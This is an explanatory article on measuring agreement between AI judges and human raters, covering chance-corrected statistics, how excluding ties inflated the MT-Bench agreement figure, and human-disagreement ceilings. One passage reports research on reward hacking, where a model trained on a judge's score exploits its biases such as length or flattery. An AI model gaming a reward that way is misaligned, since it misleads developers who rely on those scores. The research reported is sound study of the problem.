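# Agreement rates between AI judges and human raters across model generations

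## What an agreement rate measures

An AI judge is a language model asked to score an answer or choose the better of two. The answers mostly come from other language models, and most of the tasks have no answer key. These tasks include writing a travel post about Hawaii, summarising a news article and explaining monetary policy to a five-year-old. People can grade such answers, but this takes time and money. Older automatic metrics count the words an answer shares with a reference text, which is cheap but works poorly for open-ended writing. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the AI judge as an attempt to get something close to an expert's detailed assessment for the price of an automatic metric.

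An agreement rate is the share of items on which two verdicts are the same. Here, a rater is a person who does the same task as the AI judge, and a label is one recorded verdict on one item, from a single rater or from several raters combined. Developers who let an AI judge work alone usually cite its high agreement rate with human raters as evidence that it works.

AI judges work alone mainly in ranking models and in training them. To rank models, a judge compares two models' answers to the same questions and picks a winner for each, and the wins are tallied into a leaderboard. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, something scores them, and the training procedure shifts the model toward the answers that scored well. Where no program can check the answer, the judge's score often serves as that reward. A single judge can do both jobs. In an experiment in *Rubricon* (2026),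 Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored a smaller model's practice answers to health questions, then graded the trained model on questions held back for the test. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model under five different judges and found that results varied substantially because of the choice of judge alone.

### From prompt to verdict to label

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) provided the prompt that many later studies adapted. The prompt contains a user's question and two answers, marked A and B, with instructions to compare the answers impartially on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore their order and length. The judge writes a short explanation, then a code meaning that A is better, B is better or the two are tied.

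One of the paper's examples begins with a multiple-choice question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. The user then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. Assistant A, a model not trained for conversation, returns three nearly identical lines about the money supply. Assistant B writes a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. The judge is GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. It prefers B's answer, which it describes as "relevant and accurate", and describes A's as repetitive.

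An AI judge's choice between two answers can depend on their order. When GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan, it preferred whichever came first and each time described that one as more detailed. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran every comparison twice with the order swapped, counting a win only if the same answer won both times and a tie otherwise.

A rater then reads the same two answers about the Federal Reserve. The item counts as 1 if the rater also picks B, and as 0 if the rater picks A or calls a tie. The agreement rate is the average of these scores. Zheng and colleagues define it as the probability that two randomly chosen judges, one of each kind, agree on a randomly chosen question. On that measure, they reported more than 80% agreement between GPT-4 and people, excluding ties.

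### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who toss coins instead of reading will agree on half of all two-way choices. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey from 2008, work through the standard correction with a table of 100 items. Their example concerns two people classifying sentences, but the arithmetic is the same for an AI judge and a rater choosing between answers A and B:

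| | AI judge picks A | AI judge picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater picks A | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Rater picks B | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two verdicts match on 20 + 50 = 70 items, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.70. The judge picks A 30% of the time and the rater 40% of the time. If they chose independently at those rates, both would pick A on 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of items, and both would pick B on 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is therefore 0.54. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the two actually reached:

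κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one verdict is much more common than the others. Suppose a judge and a rater each mark 95% of answers as safe and 5% as unsafe. They would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an agreement rate of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

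Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of the disagreement in the data to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and it can count some disagreements as worse than others. On an ordered scale, for instance, if the rater picked A, a judge that calls a tie disagrees less than a judge that picks B.

Correcting for chance usually lowers agreement by a moderate amount. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites one dataset with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report a much larger gap in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues built, and found raw agreement about 39 percentage points above kappa on average. They attribute the gap to chance and conclude that "85% agreement" on MT-Bench amounts to a kappa of about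 0.48.

Chance cannot account for all of that gap. With three verdicts about equally common, the agreement expected by chance (p_e) is about one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. The percentage leaves out every item that the raters called a tie, while kappa appears to include those items. Norman and colleagues are right that the raw percentage makes the judge look better than it is, but part of that effect comes from which items are counted.

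### Single items and rankings

A judge can disagree with people on many items and still rank models much as they do. Suppose voters prefer model X to model Y in 60% of comparisons, and a judge picks X every time. The judge and voters agree on 60% of items. If the answers appear in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is only 0.2. Yet the judge ranks X above Y, as the voters do overall. Individual votes are noisy because people disagree with one another, and adding them up removes much of the noise.

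Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured both kinds of agreement on the same data. They had five AI judges each decide 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They then ranked the nine models once by the visitors' votes and once by each judge's verdicts. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and −1 when every pair is reversed.

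No judge agreed closely with the voters on individual items, with kappa ranging from 0.05 to 0.30. Agreement on how to rank the models varied far more. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had the highest kappa, reached a tau of 0.89, meaning it ordered two of the 36 pairs of models differently from the voters. GPT-6 Luna, which had the lowest kappa, reached a tau of 0.17 and ordered 15 pairs differently.

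Han and Kim preregistered a prediction that rankings would hold up despite low agreement on items, with a median tau above 0.8, but the median was 0.67. Averaging removes errors that fall evenly on all models, but a judge that favours one developer's models repeats the same error, and more comparisons only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *JuStRank* for testing judges directly on the rankings they produce, since agreement on items does not settle how good those rankings will be. A good ranking is also weak evidence about any single verdict, which matters to someone who uses the judge as a reward in training and so depends on the single verdicts.

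### Reliability, agreement and validity

Reliability means getting the same verdict when a measurement is repeated. *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation* (Artstein, 2012) illustrates this by comparing a mercury thermometer, whose readings vary by 0.1 °C, with an infrared one, whose readings vary by 0.4 °C. The mercury thermometer is more reliable, but if its scale sits two degrees too high, its readings will be consistently wrong. Validity is correctness relative to the standard one cares about, and repeating the measurement does not establish it.

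AI judges can fail on either count. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran each of three judges three times on the same MT-Bench items with identical settings. The most consistent judge gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of items. A judge whose verdicts change that often cannot agree consistently with any other rater. Norman and colleagues found the opposite fault in a small model, Qwen 3 8B, after reducing the randomness in its output as far as the settings allowed. Its verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable, with an alpha of 0.992 across runs. But when they showed it each pair in both orders, one position won about 69% of the time, so its consistency came partly from favouring that position.

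Agreement with raters falls somewhere between these two properties. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, class it as convergent validity, a social science term for when a new measure tracks an older one that researchers already trust. That evidence is only as good as the older measure, and they doubt that the human labels in this field deserve that trust. Instructions to raters are often vague, and studies define the same criterion in different ways. Artstein and Poesio note more generally that two observers who share a prejudice can agree and both be wrong.

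The Federal Reserve example is a small case of this. Assistant B wrote that interest rates on mortgages and car loans may go up when the Fed buys bonds, but bond purchases normally push rates down. GPT-4 called the answer accurate. B was still the better of the two, so the verdict was probably right, but a rater who knew no more about bonds would have picked B without noticing the mistake, and the item would have counted as a success for the judge despite GPT-4's error.

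Bias and random noise in a judge's scores affect training differently. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, a bias term and random noise. Averaging several runs reduces the noise but not the bias, so a model trained on the score can improve its reward by producing whatever the bias favours, such as extra length or flattery. Checking the judge against human labels will reveal only the biases that the raters don't share.

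### Four inputs

Every agreement rate depends on the judge, the raters, the items and the scoring rule. In Han and Kim's results, kappa varied sixfold across judges on the same votes and comparisons. The other three factors get less attention but can matter just as much.

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that agreement depends on the raters. The study uses SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary from 1 to 5, and one AI judge, a version of Qwen2.5, scored the same summaries. The judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

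Each crowdworker's scores correlated well with those of the rest of their panel, at about 0.62, which suggests that they weren't clicking at random. They seem to have been rating something different from what the experts rated, since their scores varied with the source article and hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary. The experts' average predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. Narayanan also tried smaller versions of the judge. As size increased 64-fold, the judge's correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05, so a developer with only the crowd's labels would have seen no progress.

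The study covers only one dataset and one family of models. The two panels differed in procedure as well as in membership, because the experts rated in two rounds and could see each other's first scores before the second. The study also doesn't establish that the experts were right. Both panels pass the usual reliability tests, so those tests could not have revealed the problem.

Norman and colleagues offer a rougher comparison of how the items affect agreement. GPT-4o agreed with the labels on 83% of items in MT-Bench, 67% in JudgeBench and 88% in RewardBench. The effect of the items is hard to separate from the effect of the label source, because MT-Bench records which answer people preferred, whereas JudgeBench records which answer is objectively correct in areas such as mathematics and coding. The scoring rule can also change the conclusion drawn from the same data. In *Judge's Verdict*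 (2025), 36 of 54 judges passed based on correlation with human scores, and adding a comparison with the kappa between human raters reduced that number to 27.

People usually compare an agreement rate from 2023 with one from 2026 because the judge has changed, but other things that affect the rate may have changed too. The raters may be different people, or the same people after three years of reading text written by models. The answers may differ more in quality, which makes the better one easier to pick. The later study may also have dropped ties that the earlier one kept.

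A perfect score does not necessarily mean that a system is good. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* gives a deliberately absurd example from search engines: if the relevant documents are defined as the top 20 results of BM25, a classic keyword-ranking method, BM25 gets a perfect score without having improved. An AI judge could likewise reach 100% agreement if raters simply copied its verdicts. A rise in the agreement rate therefore has several possible explanations. The judge may have come closer to people's preferences, or people's preferences may have come closer to the judge's. Both may have got better at recognising a good answer, or both may have started making the same mistake. The comparisons may also have become easier, with no change in the judge or the raters.

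## How the 80 percent figure was obtained in 2023

Most claims that AI judges can stand in for human raters go back to one experiment. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with human votes on two sets of chatbot answers. They reported more than 80% agreement, about the same as between two people. That figure excludes every item that either GPT-4 or the human called a tie. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people about two thirds of the time.

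### Questions, answers and raters

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, information extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and the humanities. Each question has a follow-up. In one example, the user requests a travel post about Hawaii, then asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with A. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models, ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no training in conversation. Six models make 15 pairs, which gives 1,200 comparisons for each of the two turns.

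GPT-4 judged all of these pairs. The human votes came from 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom the paper counts as experts because they were more skilled than average crowdworkers. Each judged at least 20 randomly chosen questions, voting after each of the two turns. They could skip up to five questions and see a reference solution for some maths and reasoning questions. They earned $20 for 20 questions, or about $35 an hour, which implies a little under a minute per vote. Their instructions closely followed GPT-4's prompt, with an added request to use the tie button sparingly. When a vote differed from GPT-4's, the voting page showed the rater GPT-4's verdict.

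The 2,400 comparisons received only about 3,000 votes. Haldar and Hockenmaier later found that just 761 comparisons had votes from two or more people, so the figure for human–human agreement is based on about a third of the benchmark.

The second set of answers came from Chatbot Arena, where unpaid visitors ask their own questions. Zheng and colleagues sampled 3,000 of the roughly 30,000 votes from the site's first month. The sample covered nine models and included votes from 2,114 internet addresses. Each conversation had only one voter, so the Arena data can't be used to measure how often two people agree.

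### How verdicts become ties

GPT-4 or a rater could call a tie. GPT-4's verdict also counted as a tie if it picked a different winner when the two answers swapped places. Zheng and colleagues call this rule the conservative option. The alternative was to show each pair once, in random order, and let errors caused by the order cancel out over many comparisons.

Reversals are common when the answers are similar. In a separate test, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice, then asked three judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 24%. Reversals are rare when the answers differ greatly in quality. GPT-4 was consistent in 99% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B.

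The judge gave the same verdict after the two answers were swapped in 86% of comparisons on maths and coding, but in only 42% on writing and 36% on the humanities. Dropping ties therefore removes many close calls and probably tilts the remaining sample away from the open-ended questions for which people most need an AI judge.

Human votes did not go through this filter. Raters voted on each pair once, so a vote that would have changed if the order were reversed still counts as a real preference in the data.

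### The MT-Bench results with and without ties

Zheng and colleagues reported every agreement rate both ways:

| | First turn, ties counted | First turn, ties dropped | Second turn, ties counted | Second turn, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (comparing two answers) and a rater | 66% | 85% | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 (scoring one answer at a time) and a rater | 60% | 85% | 59% | 84% |
| Two raters | 63% | 81% | 67% | 82% |

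Dropping ties removes a pair of verdicts if either one is a tie. On the first turn, this cut the comparison between GPT-4 and raters from 1,343 pairs of verdicts to 859, and the comparison between raters from 721 to 479. The published percentages and counts are enough to work out, to within about a percentage point, what happened in the full first-turn sample:

| | GPT-4 and a rater | Two raters |
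|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 54% | 54% |
| Both called a tie | 12% | 9% |
| One called a tie, the other picked a winner | 24% | 24% |
| Opposite winners | 10% | 13% |

The 66% is the sum of the first two rows. The 85% is the first row divided by the sum of the first and last rows. Most of the disagreements are in the third row, which the headline figure leaves out.

Leaving out ties is defensible because people differ in how much better an answer has to be before they name a winner. When one judge calls a tie and the other narrowly prefers an answer, they disagree only mildly. GPT-4 and a rater chose opposite winners in only about one comparison in ten. But a judge that calls a tie whenever the choice is difficult will have a high agreement rate on the remaining comparisons. The 85% figure is therefore of little use to someone who needs a verdict on every item or wants to know how the judge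 handles close calls.

Correcting for chance leaves the gap between the two figures about as wide as before. Chance agreement is one third for three equally common verdicts and one half for two, so Cohen's kappa is:

- with ties: (0.66 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.49
- without ties: (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

Kappa adjusts for agreement by chance, but not for the removal of harder items. The kappa of 0.49, usually read as moderate agreement, is close to the 0.48 that Norman and colleagues report, which supports the explanation that their kappa includes ties. For two raters, the same calculation gives about 0.45 with ties and 0.62 without.

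### Whether GPT-4 agreed with people more than they agreed with each other

Zheng and colleagues describe GPT-4's 85% as "even higher than the agreement among humans", but the data better support "about the same". The four-point gap, based on 859 and 479 pairs of verdicts, is a little under two standard errors, even on the generous assumption that all the pairs are independent. On the second turn, with ties counted, human raters agreed with each other slightly more often than GPT-4 agreed with them.

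The definition of agreement also favours GPT-4, because it compares each verdict with that of one randomly chosen person rather than the majority. In an example from the paper's appendix, three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, so human–human agreement is 1/3. If GPT-4 votes A, it matches two of the three people, so its agreement with humans is 2/3. A judge that sides with the majority will therefore agree with individuals more often than they agree with one another. The order swap may also help GPT-4, since dropping ties removes its unstable verdicts but not the raters'.

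A different definition of agreement can reverse the comparison between GPT-4 and human raters. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared each verdict with the majority human vote on the 761 comparisons that had at least two raters. Individual raters matched the majority 83% of the time and GPT-4 only 67%. The human figure is inflated because a rater's own vote apparently counts toward the majority. Zheng and colleagues report nearly identical numbers in their appendix, where an evenly split vote counts as half an agreement. Under that rule, if two raters agree on 65% of items and split on the other 35%, each scores 82.5% agreement with the majority.

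Krippendorff's alpha avoids this problem because it compares raters directly. By this measure, human raters still agreed more with each other (0.48) than with GPT-4 (0.40), so whether GPT-4 beat the human baseline on MT-Bench depends on the statistic used.

The definition of agreement matters as much in other fields. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* cites a study in which one judge had 83% agreement if it had to match at least one expert, and 51% if it had to match most of them.

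Agreement within MT-Bench also varied with the choice of raters. Some of the paper's authors voted too. With ties dropped, they agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of first-turn items and 88% of second-turn items, compared with 85% for the recruited raters. These figures are each based on only about 200 pairs of verdicts.

### Weaker judges on Chatbot Arena

The effect of dropping ties is clearest in the Arena results. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude against the same set of visitor votes. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the share of all comparisons in which the judge and the visitor picked the same winner.

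| Judge | Agreement, ties counted | Agreement, ties dropped | Comparisons left after dropping ties | Same winner, share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 1,944 of 3,066 | 55% |
| Claude | 53% | 84% | 1,475 of 3,062 | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 1,567 of 3,061 | 42% |

When ties are dropped, the three judges' agreement rates are within four points of one another. But GPT-4 and the visitor both named a winner in 63% of comparisons, compared with 48% for Claude and the visitor. The visitors' ties are the same in every row, so the difference comes from the judges. Claude's verdicts often changed with the order of the answers, and the swap rule turned those verdicts into ties. Dropping ties removes these comparisons, so a serious fault in the judge hardly affects its headline score. Zheng and colleagues noted that the other models "also perform well when they give an affirmative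 answer" but that GPT-4 gives one more often.

A small model can do well on this measure. The researchers trained Vicuna-13B, an open model far weaker than GPT-4, on 20,000 other Arena votes and tested it on the same 3,000. It agreed with voters 85.5% of the time when ties were dropped, less than two points below GPT-4, and 56.8% of the time when ties were counted.

A single agreement rate that excludes ties is therefore a poor way to compare judges, including judges from different years. If a newer model gives more stable verdicts, more of the hard comparisons will stay in its sample. Its rate without ties could then stay flat, or even fall, while it picks the right winner more often overall.

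### From one experiment to a standard justification

Zheng and colleagues wrote in the published abstract that strong judges such as GPT-4 achieve "over 80% agreement, the same level of agreement between humans". They mentioned the condition about ties only in the body of the paper.

In June 2023, LMSYS, the group that runs Chatbot Arena, added an MT-Bench score to its public ranking of models. Its post *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) described GPT-4's grading as "validated" by the paper. A month later, LMSYS (2023) was using this "fast GPT-4 based automatic evaluation pipeline" on every new model, including Llama 2 and Claude 2, while human votes built up more slowly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MT-Bench* page lists GPT-4's ratings for 34 models, compared with the six in the original human study.

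The practice of dropping ties also spread. Norman and colleagues criticise raw agreement, but in 2026 they still calculated it without ties because the 2023 paper did. They note that raw agreement is the primary result in the main tests of AI judges and in several recent successors.

Guides for software developers broadened the claim. Splunk's *How to Set Up Evals with LLM-as-Judge* cites the MT-Bench paper for the claim that AI judges can reach 80% agreement or more on "general tasks", but adds that most teams get stuck below 70% accuracy in practice. Comet's *LLM-as-a-Judge* correctly names GPT-4 but presents the human baseline as a general rule that two people reviewing the same material with the same method agree about 80% of the time. On MT-Bench, human raters agreed that often only when ties were excluded, and with ties counted they agreed 63% to 67% of the time.

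Later evidence does not support a general figure of 80%. Bavaresco (2025) tested AI judges on a wide range of language tasks and found that their reliability varied substantially with the property being judged, the raters' expertise and whether a person or a model had written the text. The paper recommended checking a judge against human verdicts before using it. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* found a median agreement rate of 83% with experts across 13 studies, but individual results ranged from 66% to 96%.

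The original claims were narrower than many later ones. Zheng and colleagues called AI judges a scalable way to "approximate human preferences" and still called human evaluation the gold standard. They said their study largely neglected safety and that it combined accuracy, relevance and creativity in a single verdict. They also recommended using AI judges alongside tests with known answers.

GPT-4 could be a poor judge of correctness. In a test with ten maths questions, each judged with the two answers in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. When GPT-4 first solved each problem separately and then used its solution as a reference, the failures fell to three.

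Another of their experiments suggests that a model can earn a higher score from GPT-4 without knowing much more. Training LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. The paper interprets this to mean that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a model "a style preferred by GPT-4 (or approximately human)". The improvement may be real, since people value clear and responsive answers, but little of it is in knowledge.

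### The effect of the grading scale

MT-Bench has GPT-4 score answers one at a time from 1 to 10, then averages the scores over 160 turns. To check these scores against human votes, Zheng and colleagues converted them into verdicts on pairs of answers. This produced more ties than direct comparison did, presumably because two answers often get the same score. With ties counted, first-turn agreement with raters was 60%, six points lower than for direct comparison. With ties dropped, agreement was 85% for both methods, so the headline figure doesn't show the difference between direct comparison, which produced it, and the single-answer scoring used for the leaderboard.

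A scale with more points should produce fewer equal scores, but it may also change how people and models use the scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with 12 graduate students and six models. All scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on each of three scales (0–5, 0–10 and 0–100), with fractions allowed. The researchers compared the average human score with the average model score using an intraclass correlation. This equals 1 when two sets of scores match exactly and, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if one side consistently scores higher than the other.

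Over all 150 items, agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale (0.85), followed by 0–100 (0.84) and 0–10 (0.81). On the 25 MT-Bench items alone, it was highest on 0–10 (0.57), followed by 0–5 (0.52) and 0–100 (0.47), but with so few items, the change in order could easily be due to chance.

The finding that the 0–10 scale performs worse overall is also uncertain, because much of the difference comes from the six male raters. Their agreement with the models fell from 0.84 on the 0–5 scale to 0.75 on the 0–10 scale, and they agreed less with one another on the 0–10 scale. The six women's agreement with the models fell only from 0.83 to 0.81. The study provides stronger evidence that the choice of scale can affect agreement than that 0–5 is the best scale.

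On MT-Bench, the average scores from people and models differed by 8.5% of the 0–5 scale's range, the smallest gap of the six benchmarks, yet the correlation was the lowest of the six. The intraclass correlation measures disagreement relative to how much the items differ from one another. If most answers deserve similar scores, even small discrepancies can obscure which answers are better. A judge's average score can then look accurate even though the judge is unreliable at choosing between two good answers.

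Li and colleagues also tested whether each model's scores stayed consistent when only the scale changed. They converted all the scores to a common range and compared them across the three scales. The average correlation was about 0.94 for judging how similar two sentences are. It was 0.74 for MT-Bench, and 0.48 for the weakest model, Mistral-7B. A different scale can therefore change which open-ended answers a judge rates highly. Two studies that use the same judge on the same answers may report different agreement rates because one uses scores out of five and the other uses scores out of ten.

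## Whether agreement among humans sets an upper limit

Disagreement among humans limits how often an AI judge can agree with them, but this limit is usually higher than the human–human agreement rate. A judge that sides with the majority can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. So if two people agree on 81% of items and a judge agrees with them on 85%, it doesn't follow that something has gone wrong or that the judge is better than a person.

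### Deriving the limit

Suppose raters choose between two answers, and each independently gives the majority verdict with probability q. Two raters agree if both give the majority verdict or both give the other one:

human–human agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

A judge that always gives the majority verdict agrees with individual raters at rate q. No judge can do better, because no other verdict matches more raters. The judge's agreement rate exceeds the rate between two human raters by (1 − q)(2q − 1). This difference is zero when raters are unanimous or evenly split, and it peaks at 12.5 percentage points when q is 0.75.

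On the first turn of MT-Bench, with ties dropped, human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. If each rater independently picks the better answer with probability q, then q² + (1 − q)² = 0.81, which gives q ≈ 0.894. A judge that always picked the better answer would therefore agree with a rater about 89% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with raters 85% of the time, which is below this upper limit.

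That calculation assumes raters disagree equally often on every item. Suppose instead that raters are unanimous on 62% of items and evenly split on the other 38%. Human–human agreement is 0.62 + 0.38 × 0.5, again 81%. But a judge can match only half the raters on an evenly split item, so the limit is now 81% too.

Every other pattern gives a limit between these two. For each item, let d be the majority's lead, meaning the share of raters who give the majority verdict minus the share who give the other. It is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous vote. On that item:

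human–human agreement = (1 + d²) / 2

upper limit = (1 + d) / 2

A human–human agreement rate of 81% means that d² averages 0.62, but the limit depends on the average of d. Since d lies between 0 and 1, it is at least as large as d², so its average is at least 0.62. The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so the average of d is at most √0.62, or about 0.787. The limit is therefore between 81% and 89%.

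| How raters divide | Human–human agreement | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| About 89 to 11 on every item | 81% | 89% |
| Unanimous on half the items, about 75 to 25 on the rest | 81% | 87% |
| Unanimous on 62% of items, evenly split on the rest | 81% | 81% |

The human–human rate alone therefore doesn't fix the limit. Finding it requires several votes on each item, which most MT-Bench comparisons lack.

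If the limit is at most 89%, GPT-4 was already within about four points of it in 2023, which would leave later judges little room to improve on the same labels. The four-point gap is a rough estimate, because dropping GPT-4's ties leaves a different set of comparisons from dropping the raters' ties. There is more room when ties count as a third verdict. GPT-4 scored 66% on that measure, and the 63% human–human rate is compatible with any limit from 63% to 78%.

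*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) reaches a similar number by calculating a limit on raters' accuracy when the correct answers are unknown. It assumes that a rater is at least as likely to be right on items that another rater gets right. Two raters must then agree at least as often as the product of their accuracies, so the average rater's accuracy can't exceed the square root of the panel's average agreement. (That average includes each rater's perfect agreement with themselves, which matters little in a large panel.) If raters agree 81% of the time, the limit is about 90%. A judge that was always right would agree with raters only when they were right, so its average agreement with them couldn't be much above 90% either.

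### Comparing the judge with a held-out person

Many studies score the judge against a pooled label, which is the majority, mean or median of several people's ratings. Pooling changes the limit, since a judge can in principle match the majority verdict on every item. It also makes the target easier for anyone to match, because individual errors tend to cancel out. In the first pattern in the table, a rater who agrees with any one other person 81% of the time would match the majority of five others about 89% of the time. A study that compares the judge's agreement with a pooled label to the agreement between individual raters therefore gives the judge an advantage unrelated to its ability.

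A fairer baseline holds out one rater, pools the others, scores the held-out rater against that pool, and repeats this for every rater. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, applied this baseline to three software engineering datasets for which earlier studies had already identified a best AI judge. One dataset contains 400 commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to changes in code. Six volunteers scored each message from 0 to 4 on how well it described what had changed, and again on how well it explained why. The results for "Why", measured with Krippendorff's alpha, were:

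| Comparison | Alpha |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the pooled label | 0.75 |
| Individual raters with one another | 0.69 |
| A held-out rater and the pooled label of the other five | 0.78 |
| GPT-4 and individual raters | 0.65 |

In the first two rows, GPT-4 appears better than a person, with a lead of about 0.05. Against the held-out rater, it trails by 0.03, a difference that is not statistically significant. Comparing the second and fourth rows avoids pooling and puts GPT-4 0.04 behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.07. On this task, GPT-4 was probably slightly worse than a typical rater.

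The correction was larger for code readability, where nine students rated 124 Java snippets. The judge, Mistral Large, reached 0.28 against the pooled label, which was higher than the 0.23 between individual students but lower than the 0.40 a held-out student reached. Over all items, people scored higher than the original judges on every criterion in all three datasets, although the readability gap could be due to chance. Models from 2026 showed no consistent improvement.

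*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) uses a similar baseline but calls it an upper bound. It repeatedly draws one person's rating for each item and measures how well these ratings match the pooled ones. The paper warns that models may exceed the bound because it is an estimate. But even a perfect estimate would only measure how well a typical person matches the pooled ratings, and a judge that follows the majority could match them more often.

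The sampled person's rating is also part of the pool, which raises the apparent human score. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this kind of overlap by splitting each item's raters into two groups, using one group's labels to set the ceiling and the other's to score the model. If a model beats the ceiling by more than the margin of error, the paper's fixed rule treats the result as a sign that the ceiling is too low, the model has seen the test labels, or the two calculations followed different procedures. That rule is sensible for a true upper limit, but a model can beat a held-out person without any of these problems.

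### Disputed items

An average over a whole dataset can hide how a judge behaves when people disagree, so *Beyond correlation* (2024) recommended grouping items by how uncertain the human labels are. AI judges often seem to do best, relative to people, on the most disputed items. On the half of the commit messages whose "Why" scores differed by at least two points, GPT-4's alpha with the pooled label was 0.63, while the raters' alpha with one another was 0.40. He et al. found that a held-out rater reached 0.57 on the same messages, so most of GPT-4's lead came from pooling. The remaining difference of 0.06 was not statistically significant.

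GPT-4-turbo still led after this correction on a second dataset. Three people had scored the content adequacy of each of 1,163 short code descriptions from 1 to 5. Where all three scores differed, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the pooled label was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while a held-out person's alpha was close to zero.

To find out whether this showed better judgment, He and colleagues removed one of the three human raters and scored that person as if they were the AI judge. They counted a description as disputed if the other two raters disagreed about it. The human judge beat the remaining raters by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo, scored on the same descriptions against the same two raters, beat them by only 0.26 and 0.30.

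The AI judge's apparent advantage on disputed items comes from how the items were chosen. If a study selects items because two people disagreed, those two will look unreliable on them, even if one of them just made a careless mistake. The selection doesn't lower the score of a third person or an AI judge, because their ratings weren't used to choose the items. The AI judge's lead is therefore no evidence that it resolves disputed items better than a person would, and in this test a person had a larger lead.

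The commit messages had six raters, so another check used three raters' scores to identify disputed messages and the other three raters' scores as the labels for comparison. GPT-4's lead on "Why" fell to almost nothing (0.03). These controls need large panels. The code descriptions had only three raters each, so holding one out leaves a pool of two, which removes little noise. He et al. put the minimum for a useful held-out baseline at four raters.

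He and colleagues also propose a summary score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, that gives more weight to items on which people agree. Random scoring gets 0, and a judge that agrees with individual raters as closely as they agree with each other gets 1. GPT-4 scored 0.87 on "Why". Despite the name, a judge can score above 1, but they caution that this does not necessarily mean its judgments are more accurate.

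### Tests for replacing a rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the held-out comparison into a yes-or-no decision. For each item, the test checks whether the judge or the held-out rater agrees with more of the remaining raters. A tie counts in favour of both. The results are the percentage of items counted in favour of the judge and the percentage counted in favour of the held-out rater.

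The judge then gets an allowance of 10 percentage points against crowdworkers, 15 against skilled raters and 20 against experts, because it is cheaper. It beats a rater if its percentage is significantly higher than the rater's percentage minus the allowance. It passes the test if it beats at least half the raters, after a correction for running several comparisons. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. They also prove that the best possible judge on this measure always gives the majority verdict or, for numerical scores, the average rating.

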